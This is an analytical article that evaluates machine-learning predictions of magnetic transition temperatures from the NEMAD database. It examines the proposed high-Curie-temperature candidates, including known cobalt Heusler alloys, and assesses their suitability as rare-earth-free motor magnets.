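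But they tested each model on its own dataset. If the first dataset wrongly lists copper as a ferromagnet at some temperature, a model that correctly predicts otherwise loses points. The low score therefore reflects wrong answers in the test as well as bad training data. The two datasets also contain different compounds, which can also affect the scores. Testing both models on the hand-checked compounds would have shown how much the wrong training entries harmed the predictions.

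The effect in NEMAD should be smaller. Court and Cole's records had a precision of 73%, compared with 97% for NEMAD's 2024 sample. Models trained on NEMAD already reach an R² of 0.86 or 0.87, about the same as on the hand-checked data, so correcting NEMAD's remaining errors may not raise the models' scores by much.

Ajaib and colleagues' results point to a different weakness, uneven coverage of chemical families. Before their final cross-validation, they dropped the oxides and the carbon- and phosphorus-rich compounds because the model did poorly on them. Those two groups make up 43% of their data. The resulting R² of 0.85 applies only to the remaining alloys and intermetallic compounds, so it isn't a reliable guide for screening oxides.

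Abedi Orang and colleagues raised R² further, to 0.91, by using a graph neural network's internal numbers as input features for CatBoost. Each graph is built from the formula alone, with every element linked to every other, and the network learns which combinations of elements matter. The network's own temperature predictions were worse than CatBoost's, with an R² of 0.78. Because the improvement required no data on where the atoms are, the earlier features had apparently left out some of the information in the formula.

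### Did the crystal structure make the difference?

Schoener and colleagues, at the University at Buffalo, reported the largest improvement over NEMAD's own models. They gave their graph neural network the measured position of every atom, taken from structures in the ICSD, and compared three sets of results:

| Data | Input to the model | Curie MAE | Néel MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEMAD, published scores | formula | 56 K | 38 K |
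| NEMAD matched to the ICSD by formula | full structure | 44.7 K | 28.9 K |
| NEMAD matched by formula and space group | full structure | 37.3 K | 22.6 K |

The error falls by a third for Curie temperatures and by 41% for Néel temperatures between the first row and the last. Schoener and colleagues attribute this to the structural information. But the first row repeats NEMAD's published scores, which came from a different kind of model tested on different compounds, so the comparison changes the data and the model as well as the input.

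The matched compounds are not a typical sample of NEMAD. Curie temperatures outnumber Néel temperatures by about two to one in the full database, but Néel temperatures are the majority in both matched sets. Many alloys with unusual proportions probably dropped out because they have no ICSD entry of their own, and the compounds that remain may be easier to predict.

Repeated structures could also have made the test easier. The ICSD often has several measurements of the same crystal, and Schoener and colleagues allowed more than one of them to match the same NEMAD entry. They used 80% of the data for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, and mention no step to keep such duplicates together. If one of two nearly identical structures with the same temperature was in the training set and the other in the test set, the network could get the test temperature right by memorizing the training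 example. The set matched by formula alone has 11,292 Néel temperatures, more than twice the 5,389 different antiferromagnetic compounds in the preprint. This suggests that repeats were common, although NEMAD had grown since the preprint.

As an outside check, Schoener and colleagues predicted Néel temperatures for materials in MAGNDATA, a hand-curated database. They report that the median error was comparable to the average error in their own test. However, the median doesn't reflect how large the worst errors are. For errors of 20, 30 and 100 K, the median is 30 K, while the average is 50 K. The predictions could therefore be less accurate on MAGNDATA even if the median error there equals the earlier average. They chose the median because a few outliers can distort the average of a small sample, which is reasonable. But they don't report removing materials that were already in the training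 data, and there must be some overlap because MAGNDATA and NEMAD both draw on published measurements. The check also leaves out Curie temperatures, the quantity predicted for the 25 candidates.

Burganova and colleagues, by contrast, found that structural information did not measurably improve CatBoost's predictions, so they used only the composition. They had first trained the model on composition alone, then added the crystal's symmetry, and then further structural features.

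The two results are compatible because the models received different kinds of structural information. CatBoost received a fixed list of numbers that summarize a crystal, while the Buffalo network received the distances between neighbouring atoms, on which the exchange interaction directly depends. Summary features can easily miss these distances, because two compounds with the same symmetry may have their magnetic atoms spaced very differently.

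A compound's formula also carries information about its structure. Most compounds with the formula of a common mineral type have the same arrangement of atoms, and a model can learn this from the proportions of the elements. In these cases, structural features help only with the exceptions. Long, Fortunato and colleagues (2019), in *An accelerating approach of designing ferromagnetic materials via machine learning modeling*, found that composition alone gave useful predictions for 2,805 intermetallic compounds, but adding structure improved them. Belot and colleagues suggest that structural data help most when the compounds have similar structures, and may make predictions worse in a large and varied collection.

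Another possibility is that Burganova and colleagues are right, and the Buffalo improvement came from the selection of compounds and the repeated structures. A team could test this by training a formula-only model on the Buffalo data, keeping all versions of a compound on the same side of the split. Compounds with several crystal forms, like iron germanide, would be especially informative, because a model could only tell the forms apart by their structure.

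## What are the 25 high-temperature compounds, and are they new?

Itani and colleagues found the 25 compounds by filtering the Materials Project in several steps. The abstract of the later version doesn't name them. The earlier preprint names 22 of its 62 ferromagnetic candidates. At least eight of those 22 were already known ferromagnets, with measured Curie temperatures far above 500 K. It is unclear whether any of the eight remain among the 25.

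### The screening steps

For the preprint, the team downloaded the compounds that the Materials Project marks as magnetic, along with each one's composition, magnetic type and stability. They then narrowed the list as follows:

1. They removed every material already in NEMAD.
2. They ran their classification model on the rest and kept a compound only if the model and the Materials Project gave it the same magnetic type. This left 602 ferromagnets and 237 antiferromagnets.
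3. They predicted a Curie temperature for each ferromagnet and a Néel temperature for each antiferromagnet.
4. They kept a ferromagnet if XGBoost and the neural networks both predicted a Curie temperature above 500 K, and an antiferromagnet if XGBoost predicted a Néel temperature above 100 K.

Sixty-two ferromagnets (about a tenth) and 19 antiferromagnets (about a twelfth) passed. The rule for antiferromagnets was looser because only one model's prediction had to qualify. The preprint's table shows nine of the 19 antiferromagnets, and the neural networks predicted a Néel temperature below 100 K for four of those nine. For TaFeO₄, XGBoost predicted 122 K and the neural networks predicted 53 K.

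According to their poster, Itani and colleagues considered only stable compounds. Databases of calculated materials usually judge stability by a compound's distance from the convex hull:

ΔE = E_form − E_hull

Here E_form is the energy change when the elements combine into the compound, and E_hull is the lowest energy that any other phase or mixture of phases can reach with the same atoms. If the distance is zero, the compound should not break down into anything else at absolute zero. KC, Mahat and colleagues (2025) caution in *Tailoring properties of Heusler alloys by elemental substitution and electron counting* that this is not a strict test. Chemists have made many compounds that lie slightly above the hull, because the calculation has errors and because heat can stabilize one that would be unstable at absolute zero.

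These are five of the 22 ferromagnetic candidates in the preprint's table, with the predictions of all three models:

| Candidate | Neural networks | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| FeCo₂Ge | 1,051 K | 1,068 K | 999 K |
| MnCo₂Si | 823 K | 991 K | 662 K |
| Li₂Fe₁₂P₇ | 734 K | 655 K | 643 K |
| LiFeRh₂ | 636 K | 690 K | 577 K |
| Fe₃PdN | 646 K | 673 K | 622 K |

The three models' predictions for FeCo₂Ge differ by at most 69 K, while those for MnCo₂Si differ by up to 329 K. Close agreement is only modest evidence that a prediction is right, because the models were all trained on the same database and can share its gaps and errors.

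### Why did 62 candidates become 25?

The later version lists 25 ferromagnetic and 13 antiferromagnetic candidates, with the same temperature thresholds. Its abstract doesn't explain the change.

The list most likely shrank from 62 compounds to 25 because the database grew. The first step removes everything already in NEMAD, so a compound stops being a candidate once the team adds an entry for it. The later release has 40,867 more entries, some of them from historical sources, which are likely to include measurements of long-known alloys. If this is the main reason, the 25 compounds are probably less familiar than the original 62.

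The team also retrained the models, which could have moved some compounds across the threshold. A compound first predicted at 520 K would drop out if its prediction fell by just over 20 K, much less than the typical error. Retraining could also have brought in new compounds, so some of the 25 may not be among the original 62.

Another possibility is that the team required more of the models to agree. But simply requiring the random forest to predict more than 500 K as well would not have removed any of the 22 compounds in the preprint's table, because its lowest prediction there is 516 K, for TaAlCo₂.

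### Known magnets under unfamiliar formulas

Physicists usually write FeCo₂Ge as Co₂FeGe and MnCo₂Si as Co₂MnSi. Both are Heusler alloys, a large family with the general formula X₂YZ, in which X and Y are transition metals and Z is an element such as aluminium, silicon or germanium. *Heusler alloys for spintronic devices* (Elphick, Frost and colleagues, 2021) traces the family to 1903, when Heusler discovered that an alloy of copper, manganese and aluminium is ferromagnetic although none of the three metals is.

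Fifteen of the 22 candidates have formulas that fit the cobalt-containing part of this family, including some mixtures. Mn₂GaCo₄Ge, for example, corresponds to equal parts of Co₂MnGa and Co₂MnGe.

At least eight of the fifteen have measured Curie temperatures. The first six in the table below come from the review by Elphick and colleagues. The value for Co₂FeGe comes from *Investigation on structural, electronic and magnetic properties of Co2FeGe Heusler alloy* (Mitra, Ahmad and colleagues, 2020). *Magnetic properties and Curie temperatures of disordered Heusler compounds* (Fischer, Karel and colleagues, 2016) gives a measured Curie temperature for Co₁.₅Fe₁.₅Si, which has the same composition as the preprint's Fe₃Co₃Si₂.

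| Preprint's formula | Usual formula | Measured | Neural networks | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MnCo₂Si | Co₂MnSi | 985 K | 823 K | 991 K | 662 K |
| MnCo₂Ge | Co₂MnGe | 905 K | 767 K | 900 K | 803 K |
| MnCo₂Sn | Co₂MnSn | 829 K | 802 K | 798 K | 767 K |
| MnGaCo₂ | Co₂MnGa | 694 K | 740 K | 668 K | 648 K |
| MnAlCo₂ | Co₂MnAl | 693 K | 805 K | 757 K | 700 K |
| AlFeCo₂ | Co₂FeAl | 1,170 K | 912 K | 928 K | 907 K |
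| FeCo₂Ge | Co₂FeGe | 1,073 K | 1,051 K | 1,068 K | 999 K |
| Fe₃Co₃Si₂ | Co₁.₅Fe₁.₅Si | 1,069 K | 1,042 K | 939 K | 913 K |

All eight are ferromagnetic well above 500 K, as predicted. The average error is 64 K for XGBoost, 99 K for the neural networks and 129 K for the random forest. XGBoost's average error was about the same in the team's own test, at 62 K. These results are good evidence that the model works for cobalt-based Heusler alloys, but they also show that these eight candidates were not new high-temperature magnets.

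XGBoost also did better than at least one calculation from quantum mechanics. *First-principles study of exchange stiffness constant of half-metallic Heusler alloys Co2MnZ* (2024) reports calculated Curie temperatures of 1,190 K for Co₂MnSi and 1,090 K for Co₂MnAl, about 200 K and 360 K above the measured values it cites. The calculated values fall to 1,000 K and 850 K when the manganese atoms randomly share their sites with the silicon or aluminium atoms, a kind of disorder that a model using only chemical formulas cannot account for.

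The measured values are uncertain by several tens of kelvins. *Magnetic and structural properties of Co2MnSi based Heusler compound* (2018) reports 1,017 K for Co₂MnSi, based on how a crystal's length changed with heating. Elphick and colleagues list 1,000 K for Co₂FeGe, 73 K below the value in the table.

Co₂FeGe may not be a single material. When KC and colleagues melted the elements together and heated the alloy at 900 °C for three days, it separated into regions of different composition. Replacing about 6% of the cobalt with manganese made the alloy nearly uniform, and a different heat treatment might too. But if the sample in an earlier experiment was a mixture, its Curie temperature might be that of a slightly different composition.

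### Had the models already seen these alloys?

It is odd that such well-known alloys passed the first filter. The 2024 database drew on tens of thousands of articles about magnetism, and at least a few of them probably covered Co₂MnSi. NEMAD may have missed those measurements, or the filter may have failed to match different versions of the same formula. If the program compared formulas as text, an entry for "Co₂MnSi" would not match "MnCo₂Si". The preprint doesn't describe how the team compared them.

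The models' input depends only on the proportions of the elements, so Co₂MnSi and MnCo₂Si give exactly the same features. If the compound was in the training data under its usual name, Co₂MnSi, the prediction for MnCo₂Si partly reproduced that data, which weakens the table as evidence.

XGBoost's predictions for three of the eight alloys are within 6 K of the measured values. In the team's test, 63% of its errors were below 50 K. If the errors follow an exponential curve that fits this figure, about one of the eight predictions should be that close, though three could still be luck. XGBoost also missed Co₂FeAl by 242 K, and the random forest missed Co₂MnSi by 323 K, which would be surprising if the models had trained on correct values for these alloys. This evidence is too thin to show whether they trained on the alloys, but the team could find out by searching the training data for each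 candidate's proportions instead of its formula.

Even if the data lacked the eight alloys, it probably included close relatives. Researchers have long studied series whose composition changes gradually from one Heusler alloy to another, and a model can estimate the properties of a missing member from the rest.

The Curie temperatures of this family are also easy to estimate without machine learning. Fecher, Kandpal and colleagues, in *Slater-Pauling Rule and Curie-Temperature of Co2-based Heusler compounds*, showed that an alloy's magnetic moment per formula unit, M, usually follows from its number of valence electrons, N:

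M = N − 24

They also found that the Curie temperature rises almost in a straight line with the moment. *Competition of L21 and XA Ordering in Fe2CoAl Heusler Alloy* (2019) gives the line, which it credits to Wurmehl and colleagues, as

T_C = 23 + 181 M

with T_C in kelvins and M in Bohr magnetons. In Co₂MnSi, each cobalt atom contributes 9 valence electrons, manganese 7 and silicon 4, for a total of 29. The moment is therefore 5, and the estimated Curie temperature is 928 K, compared with a measured 985 K.

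This rule has an average error of 77 K across all eight alloys, compared with 64 K for XGBoost, 99 K for the neural networks and 129 K for the random forest. The comparison somewhat favours the rule, because its constants came from measurements on cobalt-based Heusler alloys, probably including some of these. Still, a physicist could have used it to predict that all eight were high-temperature magnets nearly two decades before the preprint. The models' advantage is that they also apply to compounds for which no such rule exists.

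### Candidates that are probably wrong

The preprint's table also includes at least one clear failure. The oxide Sr₆(CoO₃)₅, usually written Sr₆Co₅O₁₅, has predicted Curie temperatures of 642, 746 and 620 K. *Sr6Co5O15* (2010) describes its synthesis and reports magnetic measurements showing that it is an antiferromagnet with a Néel temperature of 32 K.

The classification model and the Materials Project both had to label this oxide ferromagnetic for it to reach the list, so both labels can be wrong for the same compound. Its structure, which the formula doesn't show, helps explain why. The cobalt atoms form chains, and most of the couplings within a chain favour parallel moments, but some favour opposite ones. Two cobalt atoms in each repeating unit have no moment, which weakens the coupling between chains.

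Two of the Heusler candidates, NbAlCo₂ and TaAlCo₂, also look doubtful. XGBoost predicted 609 K for both, and the neural networks predicted 770 K and 729 K. Each compound has 26 valence electrons, so the rule gives a moment of 2 and a Curie temperature of only 385 K.

Even 385 K could be too high for NbAlCo₂. The related alloy Co₂NbSn has 27 valence electrons, for which the rule gives 566 K, but *Shape memory ferromagnets* lists a Curie temperature of 119 K. The rule fails here mainly because the alloy's magnetic moment is much smaller than its electron count implies. Elphick and colleagues list a measured moment of 0.94 Bohr magnetons, about a third of the expected 3. If niobium has a similar effect in NbAlCo₂, the compound could lose its magnetism well below room temperature. Both the rule and the comparison with Co₂NbSn suggest a lower Curie temperature than the models predict, though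 only a measurement can settle this.

Researchers also already knew of two iron nitrides on the list, Fe₃RhN and Fe₃PdN. *Violation of the Rule of Parsimony* (2022) describes Fe₃RhN as a ferromagnet with a moment of 8.3 Bohr magnetons per formula unit. *Interplay of Ferromagnetic and Antiferromagnetic Interactions in Epitaxial Co3ZnN* (2025) cites a 1994 study of the magnetism of Fe₃PdN, written as PdFe₃N. Neither paper gives a Curie temperature for these nitrides, so the predicted temperatures could still be new. Not every nitride in this family is ferromagnetic, however. GaFe₃N, which also has three iron atoms for every nitrogen atom, is an antiferromagnet.

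Researchers had already measured the transition temperatures of at least nine of the 22 compounds, eight ferromagnets and one antiferromagnet. Eight of the nine predictions were correct, which is impressive, but the nine are not a random sample. Cobalt-based Heusler alloys have been studied so much partly because of their high Curie temperatures, so the predictions were more likely to be correct for the known compounds than for the unknown ones.

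If the team removed the familiar alloys from the final list, the remaining candidates are more likely to be new, but the evidence from those alloys is less relevant to them. A model that works well for Co₂MnSi may work poorly for a phosphide such as Li₂Fe₁₂P₇.

### How likely is a candidate to pass 500 K?

A predicted Curie temperature above 500 K does not guarantee a real one above 500 K. In the preprint, the best model had a root mean squared error of 105 K. If the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and are as often too high as too low, the chance that a compound really exceeds 500 K is

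P = Φ[(T_pred − 500) / σ]

where T_pred is the predicted temperature, σ is the typical error and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. A compound predicted at 600 K is 0.95 typical errors above the threshold, which gives a chance of 83%. At 510 K, the chance is 54%, little better than a coin toss.

The independent tests described earlier suggest that errors are larger for compounds outside the database. The last column shows the chances if the typical error is 50% larger:

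| Predicted Curie temperature | Chance of exceeding 500 K, error of 105 K | Chance of exceeding 500 K, error of 158 K |
|---|---|---|
| 510 K | 54% | 53% |
| 600 K | 83% | 74% |
| 700 K | 97% | 90% |

The model's errors do not follow a bell curve closely. A bell curve with the same root mean squared error, 105 K, would put only 37% of errors below 50 K, compared with 63% in the team's test. Most predictions are therefore more accurate than a bell curve implies, but a minority are much less accurate. An exponential curve fitted to the 63% figure gives a compound predicted at 600 K a 93% chance of having a Curie temperature above 500 K, and one predicted at 510 K a 59% chance. These chances are probably somewhat too high, because the exponential curve has a root mean squared error of only 71 K and so doesn't account for some of the largest errors.

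All of these figures assume that the compound is a ferromagnet, which Sr₆Co₅O₁₅ is not. In the team's test, the classification model was 90% accurate overall across its three classes. If 90% of the candidates' ferromagnetic labels were also right, the chance for a compound predicted at 600 K would fall from 83% to about 75%. The labels might be more reliable than that because they agree with the Materials Project, or less reliable because the compounds' chemistry is unfamiliar.

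### Why the highest predictions tend to be too high

Choosing the highest predictions introduces another error. A prediction can be high because the compound's Curie temperature is high or because the model overestimated it, so the top of the list will contain a larger share of overestimates than the full set.

Suppose a team screens 600 ferromagnets, of which 500 have a true Curie temperature of 400 K and 100 have one of 600 K. In both groups, the model's errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, with a typical size of 105 K. The model will predict temperatures above 500 K for about 17% of the first group, or 85 compounds, and about 83% of the second, or 83 compounds. About half of the compounds it selects will therefore have true temperatures below 500 K. The selected compounds will have an average predicted temperature of about 594 K, but an average true temperature of about 499 K.

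In this example, a compound predicted at exactly 600 K has a 55% chance of exceeding the threshold, compared with 83% in the earlier calculation. The chance is lower because this example starts with five cooler compounds for every hotter one, so even rare large errors produce many false candidates.

The models tend to keep uncertain predictions close to the average, which offsets this bias, but only if the compounds being screened are a similar mix to those in the training data. Balancing the training data increased its share of compounds with high Curie temperatures. If such compounds are rarer in the Materials Project than in the balanced set, the offset is too small and the list contains too many overestimates.

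For the eight known alloys, XGBoost's predictions are instead 46 K too low on average. But these alloys have unusually high Curie temperatures, averaging 927 K, and models tend to underestimate the highest values. Overestimation matters more for compounds predicted at 550 or 600 K, where a moderate error is enough to put a compound on the list.

Requiring two models to agree removes some overestimates. This check works best when the models make unrelated errors, but these two used the same features and much of the same data. For NbAlCo₂, both models predicted values far above the estimate from the electron count.

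### "Previously unrecognized" compounds

In the university's announcement, Potier calls the 25 compounds "previously unrecognized". This could mean that nobody had made them, or that researchers knew of the compounds but not that they stay magnetic at high temperatures. The screening cannot establish either, because it checked only whether a compound was already in NEMAD.

The preprint is more careful about the evidence, though not about novelty. It describes the search as a way to find "novel materials", but it also notes in the caption of its candidate table that the predictions are "yet to be verified by experiments", and it strongly encourages researchers to test them. Earlier experiments had already tested the predictions for the eight Heusler alloys.

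The word "unrecognized" may fit the final 25 better if the larger database removed the known magnets. To justify the word, the team would need to search the wider literature for each compound under every common way of writing its formula. A quick search would have shown that Co₂MnSi was already a known magnet, while more obscure compounds might require checking handbooks and old journals. If the search found no earlier report of a compound's magnetism, the compound could reasonably be called a new candidate, but it would still be only a prediction.

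### Has anyone tested the candidates?

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have set out to test the NEMAD candidates. Researchers have instead used the database for further computer modelling. Mahata and Priefer searched it for magnets that are easy to demagnetize, and Burganova and colleagues screened it for frustrated magnets, in which competing interactions prevent the magnetic moments from settling into a simple pattern. Neither study made or measured the candidates.

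A basic test is routine for a laboratory that makes alloys. KC and colleagues melted pure metals together in an electric arc under argon, turning each sample over and remelting it at least four or five times to mix it. They then sealed the samples in evacuated quartz tubes and heated them for three days. After checking the composition and crystal structure, they measured the magnetization as the temperature rose and found the Curie temperature from the curve.

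Checking for other phases is essential because a small amount of a strongly magnetic impurity could make a failed candidate look successful. KC and colleagues found that X-ray diffraction could miss a second phase making up less than about 5% of a sample, so they also examined their samples under microscopes. Oxides, nitrides and compounds containing lithium would need to be prepared differently, and some candidates may be much harder to make than the Heusler alloys.

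Other groups have tested predictions about magnets experimentally. Fecher and colleagues used their rule to predict that Co₂FeSi would have a Curie temperature clearly above 1,000 K. Earlier papers had reported only that it was above 980 K. The group made new samples and measured 1,100 ± 20 K. Like several NEMAD candidates, Co₂FeSi was already known, but the prediction led to a better measurement.

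*Automated computation of materials properties* (2018) describes a larger search for new magnets among Heusler compounds, which led to the synthesis of two. One was Co₂MnTi, with a predicted Curie temperature of 940 K. Only about two dozen known magnets have Curie temperatures that high. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes another project, in which three American universities built a magnet database of more than 3,800 entries and used machine learning to predict several cobalt nitrides. The team then made the compounds and found they had high Curie temperatures and high magnetic anisotropy.

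The most useful first experiments would be on candidates unlike the cobalt-based Heusler alloys. Measuring Co₂MnSi again would reveal little about the models, but measuring Li₂Fe₁₂P₇ would test whether they are accurate for a less familiar kind of compound. Testing some compounds with predictions just below 500 K would also help, because measuring only the top candidates cannot show how many good magnets the screening missed.

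## Would a high Curie temperature make a compound useful in an electric-vehicle motor?

A motor magnet needs a high Curie temperature, but many materials that have one would be useless in a motor. The magnet must also produce a strong field from a small volume and withstand opposing magnetic fields, even when hot. The NEMAD models don't predict how strong a magnet a compound would make or how well it would resist demagnetization.

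### What a magnet goes through in a motor

In many electric cars, the motor that drives the wheels has permanent magnets embedded in its rotor, the part that turns. Coils in the stator, the stationary part around the rotor, produce a rotating field that pulls the magnets along. McCallum, Lewis and colleagues (2014) explain in *Practical Aspects of Modern and Future Permanent Magnets* that carmakers favour this design because it is efficient, delivers high torque over a wide range of speeds, and is light for its power. These advantages disappear if the magnets are weak, because weaker magnets have to be larger. Size matters most in hybrid cars, where the motor has to fit between the engine and the wheel wells.

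The coils can also produce a field that opposes the magnets. As the rotor speeds up, its magnets induce a rising voltage in the coils, which can exceed the voltage that the car's electronics supply. The controller then sends a current through the coils to produce this opposing field. A short circuit can produce one by accident. Durgun, Ohmer and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Maximum Utilization of Heavy Rare Earths in Sintered Nd–Fe–B Magnets*, simulated a short circuit in a typical electric-vehicle motor. The flux density (the total field inside the material) fell to about 1 tesla (T) in much of the larger magnets and about 0.8 T at their edges. Magnets like the ones they tested contribute about 1.43 T, so the opposing field at the edges would be roughly 0.6 T, or somewhat less in a hot magnet.

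McCallum and colleagues give 150–200 °C (423–473 K) as the temperature range for demanding uses such as vehicle motors. A magnet weakens well before it reaches its Curie temperature. Close to that temperature, the magnetization falls roughly as

M(T) ≈ M(0) × (1 − T/T_C)^(1/3)

The threshold for the NEMAD candidates is a Curie temperature of 500 K. A compound at that threshold would retain only about 38% of its full magnetization at 473 K, so a candidate that barely passes would be a poor motor magnet even if its predicted Curie temperature were exactly right.

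The magnet also must not corrode, crack or slowly lose its field over its life in a vehicle motor, which McCallum and colleagues expect to be more than ten years.

### Why neodymium magnets contain dysprosium or terbium

The main compound in neodymium-iron-boron magnets, Nd₂Fe₁₄B, has a Curie temperature of about 585 K. Eight of the preprint's candidates have higher measured values, some nearly twice as high. Nd₂Fe₁₄B is still an excellent magnet because its crystal alternates between layers of iron and layers containing neodymium, which hold the magnetization in one direction.

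Nd-Fe-B magnets lose coercivity as they heat up. *Most frequently asked questions about the coercivity of Nd-Fe-B permanent magnets* (Li, Sepehri-Amin and colleagues, 2021) gives a coercivity of about 1.2 T for a common commercial grade at room temperature. This falls to about 0.2 T at about 160 °C, which the paper gives as the operating temperature of motor magnets. The opposing field in the simulated short circuit would permanently demagnetize parts of such a magnet.

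Manufacturers solve this by replacing some of the neodymium with dysprosium or terbium, which raise the anisotropy. Replacing 30% of the neodymium with dysprosium raises the coercivity at room temperature to 3.0 T, so enough remains when the magnet is hot. According to McCallum and colleagues, magnets for use at 220 °C can contain as much as 12% dysprosium by weight. Terbium is more effective. The anisotropy field, the field needed to turn the magnetization from the easiest direction to the hardest, is about 7.5 T for Nd₂Fe₁₄B, 15 T for the dysprosium version and 22 T for the terbium version.

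Manufacturers can save most of the dysprosium or terbium by putting it only where it is needed. They coat a finished magnet with a source of the element and heat it to 800–1,000 °C for several hours. The element spreads along the boundaries between the grains, the small crystals that make up the magnet, and forms a shell around each one that resists demagnetization. Durgun and colleagues raised the coercivity from 1.27 to 2.15 T with only 0.41% terbium by weight, while the remanence fell from 1.43 to about 1.41 T. They also tried applying terbium only to the edges and corners, where the opposing field is strongest.

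Changing the motor's design can also reduce the coercivity its magnets need. *Development of Heavy-Rare-Earth-Free Hot-Deformed Nd-Fe-B Magnets*, from Japan's science ministry (MEXT), describes magnets without dysprosium or terbium that went into mass production for hybrid cars. The motor magnets in these cars had traditionally contained 8–10% dysprosium. The new magnets matched ones with 4–5% dysprosium, and a redesigned rotor reduced the opposing field enough to make up the difference.

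### Energy product and hardness

Two numbers give a quick idea of whether a compound could become a strong permanent magnet. The first is the maximum energy product, (BH)max, which measures the magnetic energy a magnet can supply to the space around it per unit of its volume. A magnet with half the energy product has to be about twice as large to do the same job.

The upper limit follows from the magnetization. If a magnet keeps its full magnetization M_s in an opposing field of strength h, the flux density inside it is μ₀(M_s − h). The product of the two is μ₀(M_s − h)h, which is largest when h is half of M_s:

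(BH)max = μ₀M_s² / 4

*Large magnetocrystalline anisotropy in tetragonally distorted Heuslers* (Matsushita, Madjarova and colleagues, 2017) gives the magnetization of Nd₂Fe₁₄B as 1,280 kA/m. Multiplied by μ₀, this is 1.61 T, which limits the energy product to about 515 kJ/m³. Real magnets fall short because they also contain non-magnetic material. *Prediction on Properties of Rare-earth 2-17-X Magnets Ce2Fe17-xCoxCN* (2020) allows 10% of the volume for this, which lowers the limit to about 417 kJ/m³. The commercial grade that Li and colleagues describe already reaches about 400 kJ/m³, so Nd₂Fe₁₄B magnets have little room to improve.

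Iron has a much higher limit, about 920 kJ/m³, because its magnetization at room temperature is about 2.15 T. But a magnet can reach its limit only if it keeps its magnetization in an opposing field of half M_s, which is 0.8 T for Nd₂Fe₁₄B and 1.1 T for iron. Iron can't reach its limit because a far weaker field demagnetizes it.

The second number, the hardness parameter, compares the anisotropy with the magnetization:

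κ = √[K₁ / (μ₀M_s²)]

K₁ is the main anisotropy constant. *Calculation of the magnetic properties of quarternary ThMn12-type compounds* (2023) classes a material as hard if κ is above 1, semi-hard between 0.1 and 1, and soft below 0.1. With a K₁ of 4.4 MJ/m³, Nd₂Fe₁₄B has a κ of 1.46. *Ab Initio Magnetic Properties of Rare-Earth Lean Nd-based Hard Magnets* (2023) gives 1.54, which corresponds to a slightly higher K₁.

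A material with κ above 1 can in principle become a permanent magnet of any shape. Shape matters because a magnet's own poles create a field that opposes its magnetization. This field is weak in a long bar magnetized along its length, but in a thin plate magnetized through its thickness it is almost as large as M_s. The anisotropy field is

H_A = 2K₁ / (μ₀M_s) = 2κ²M_s

so at κ = 1 it is twice the largest field that the magnet's own poles can produce.

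That margin is smaller than it looks, because coercivity in real magnets is far below the anisotropy field. In ordinary neodymium magnets it is only 15–20% as large. Li and colleagues trace this to a ferromagnetic layer about 3 nanometres thick between the grains, which lets a reversal of magnetization in one grain spread to the next. A compound whose crystal has good magnetic properties can therefore still make a poor magnet until someone works out how to process it.

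Searches for magnets without rare earths usually set limits for several properties. Jami, Bhagat and Bhattacharya (2025), in *Data-driven high-throughput search for the accelerated discovery...*, require a magnetization above 1 T, a Curie temperature above 550 K and an anisotropy constant K₁ above 1 MJ/m³. *Data-driven design of a new class of rare-earth free permanent magnets* (2021) uses the same limits for magnetization and anisotropy and adds a minimum of 1 for the magnetic hardness parameter κ. Its minimum Curie temperature is only 400 K (127 °C), which would be too low for most vehicle motors. NEMAD's screening set a limit for Curie temperature but not for magnetization or anisotropy.

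### Why cubic crystals are usually too soft

In a hexagonal crystal such as cobalt's, the magnetization can have a single easy axis. If θ is the angle between the magnetization and this axis, the anisotropy energy per unit of volume is approximately

E = K₁ sin²θ

To reverse, the magnetization of a uniform crystal has to turn through 90°, where the energy cost is the full K₁.

A cubic crystal has no single special axis, because its three edges are equivalent. The energy is

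E = K₁(α₁²α₂² + α₂²α₃² + α₃²α₁²)

where each α is the cosine of the angle between the magnetization and one edge. Iron's magnetization prefers to lie along an edge. Turning it from one edge to the next costs at most K₁/4, and two such turns reverse it. Iron's K₁ is about 0.05 MJ/m³, so the barrier is only about 0.012 MJ/m³, compared with 4.4 MJ/m³ for Nd₂Fe₁₄B.

McCallum and colleagues note that an alloy of 65% iron and 35% cobalt has the highest magnetization of any known material, 2.43 T, but it is cubic and has very low anisotropy. It can still be used in a permanent magnet if it is made into thin, elongated particles, whose shape makes them easier to magnetize along their length. Alnico magnets work this way. However, the particles have to be embedded in a non-magnetic material, which reduces the magnetization to about 60% of the alloy's theoretical value.

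Most Heusler alloys are cubic too, although some can be stretched along one edge, which makes them tetragonal. Matsushita and colleagues calculated the most stable shape of 30 Heusler compounds based on iron or cobalt and found that 15 were tetragonal. Only six of those had a single easy axis. The other nine are unsuitable for permanent magnets because their moments tend to lie in a plane, where they can rotate almost freely.

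Adding small atoms can also stretch the crystal. Gao, Opahle and colleagues (2019), in *Designing rare-earth free permanent magnets in Heusler alloys via interstitial doping*, calculated the effects of placing hydrogen, boron, carbon or nitrogen atoms in gaps in the crystals of 128 cubic Heusler alloys. They found 32 combinations with a single easy axis and an anisotropy above 0.4 MJ/m³, though the modified compounds might be hard to make. A tetragonal crystal is also not enough by itself. *Heteroepitaxial growth of tetragonal Mn2.7-xFexGa1.3 (0 ≤ x ≤ 1.2) Heusler films* (2017) describes tetragonal compounds of manganese with gallium or germanium that have large anisotropy and high Curie temperatures but too little magnetization.

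Jami and colleagues used crystal symmetry as an early filter, keeping only the 2,496 hexagonal or tetragonal compounds out of 8,372 two-element compounds from the Materials Project. A similar filter would probably have removed most of NEMAD's named ferromagnetic candidates, since 13 of the 22 fit the Heusler formula Co₂YZ, counting mixtures, and two more are closely related.

### Four of the candidates as motor magnets

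The preprint's table of candidates gives predicted transition temperatures but no magnetization or anisotropy. For some of the compounds, other studies supply enough data for a rough assessment:

| Material | Curie temperature | Magnetization | Limit on energy product | Anisotropy | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nd₂Fe₁₄B | 585 K | 1.61 T | 515 kJ/m³ | 4.4 MJ/m³ | 1.46 |
| Iron | 1,043 K | 2.15 T | 920 kJ/m³ | 0.05 MJ/m³ (cubic) | 0.12 |
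| Co₂FeAl | 1,170 K | 1.3 T | 330 kJ/m³ | negligible (cubic) | close to 0 |
| Co₂MnGa, strained film | 694 K (bulk) | about 1.0 T | about 200 kJ/m³ | 0.33 MJ/m³ | about 0.64 |

Iron's κ of 0.12 is just inside the semi-hard range, but this overstates its hardness because the classification assumes a single easy axis.

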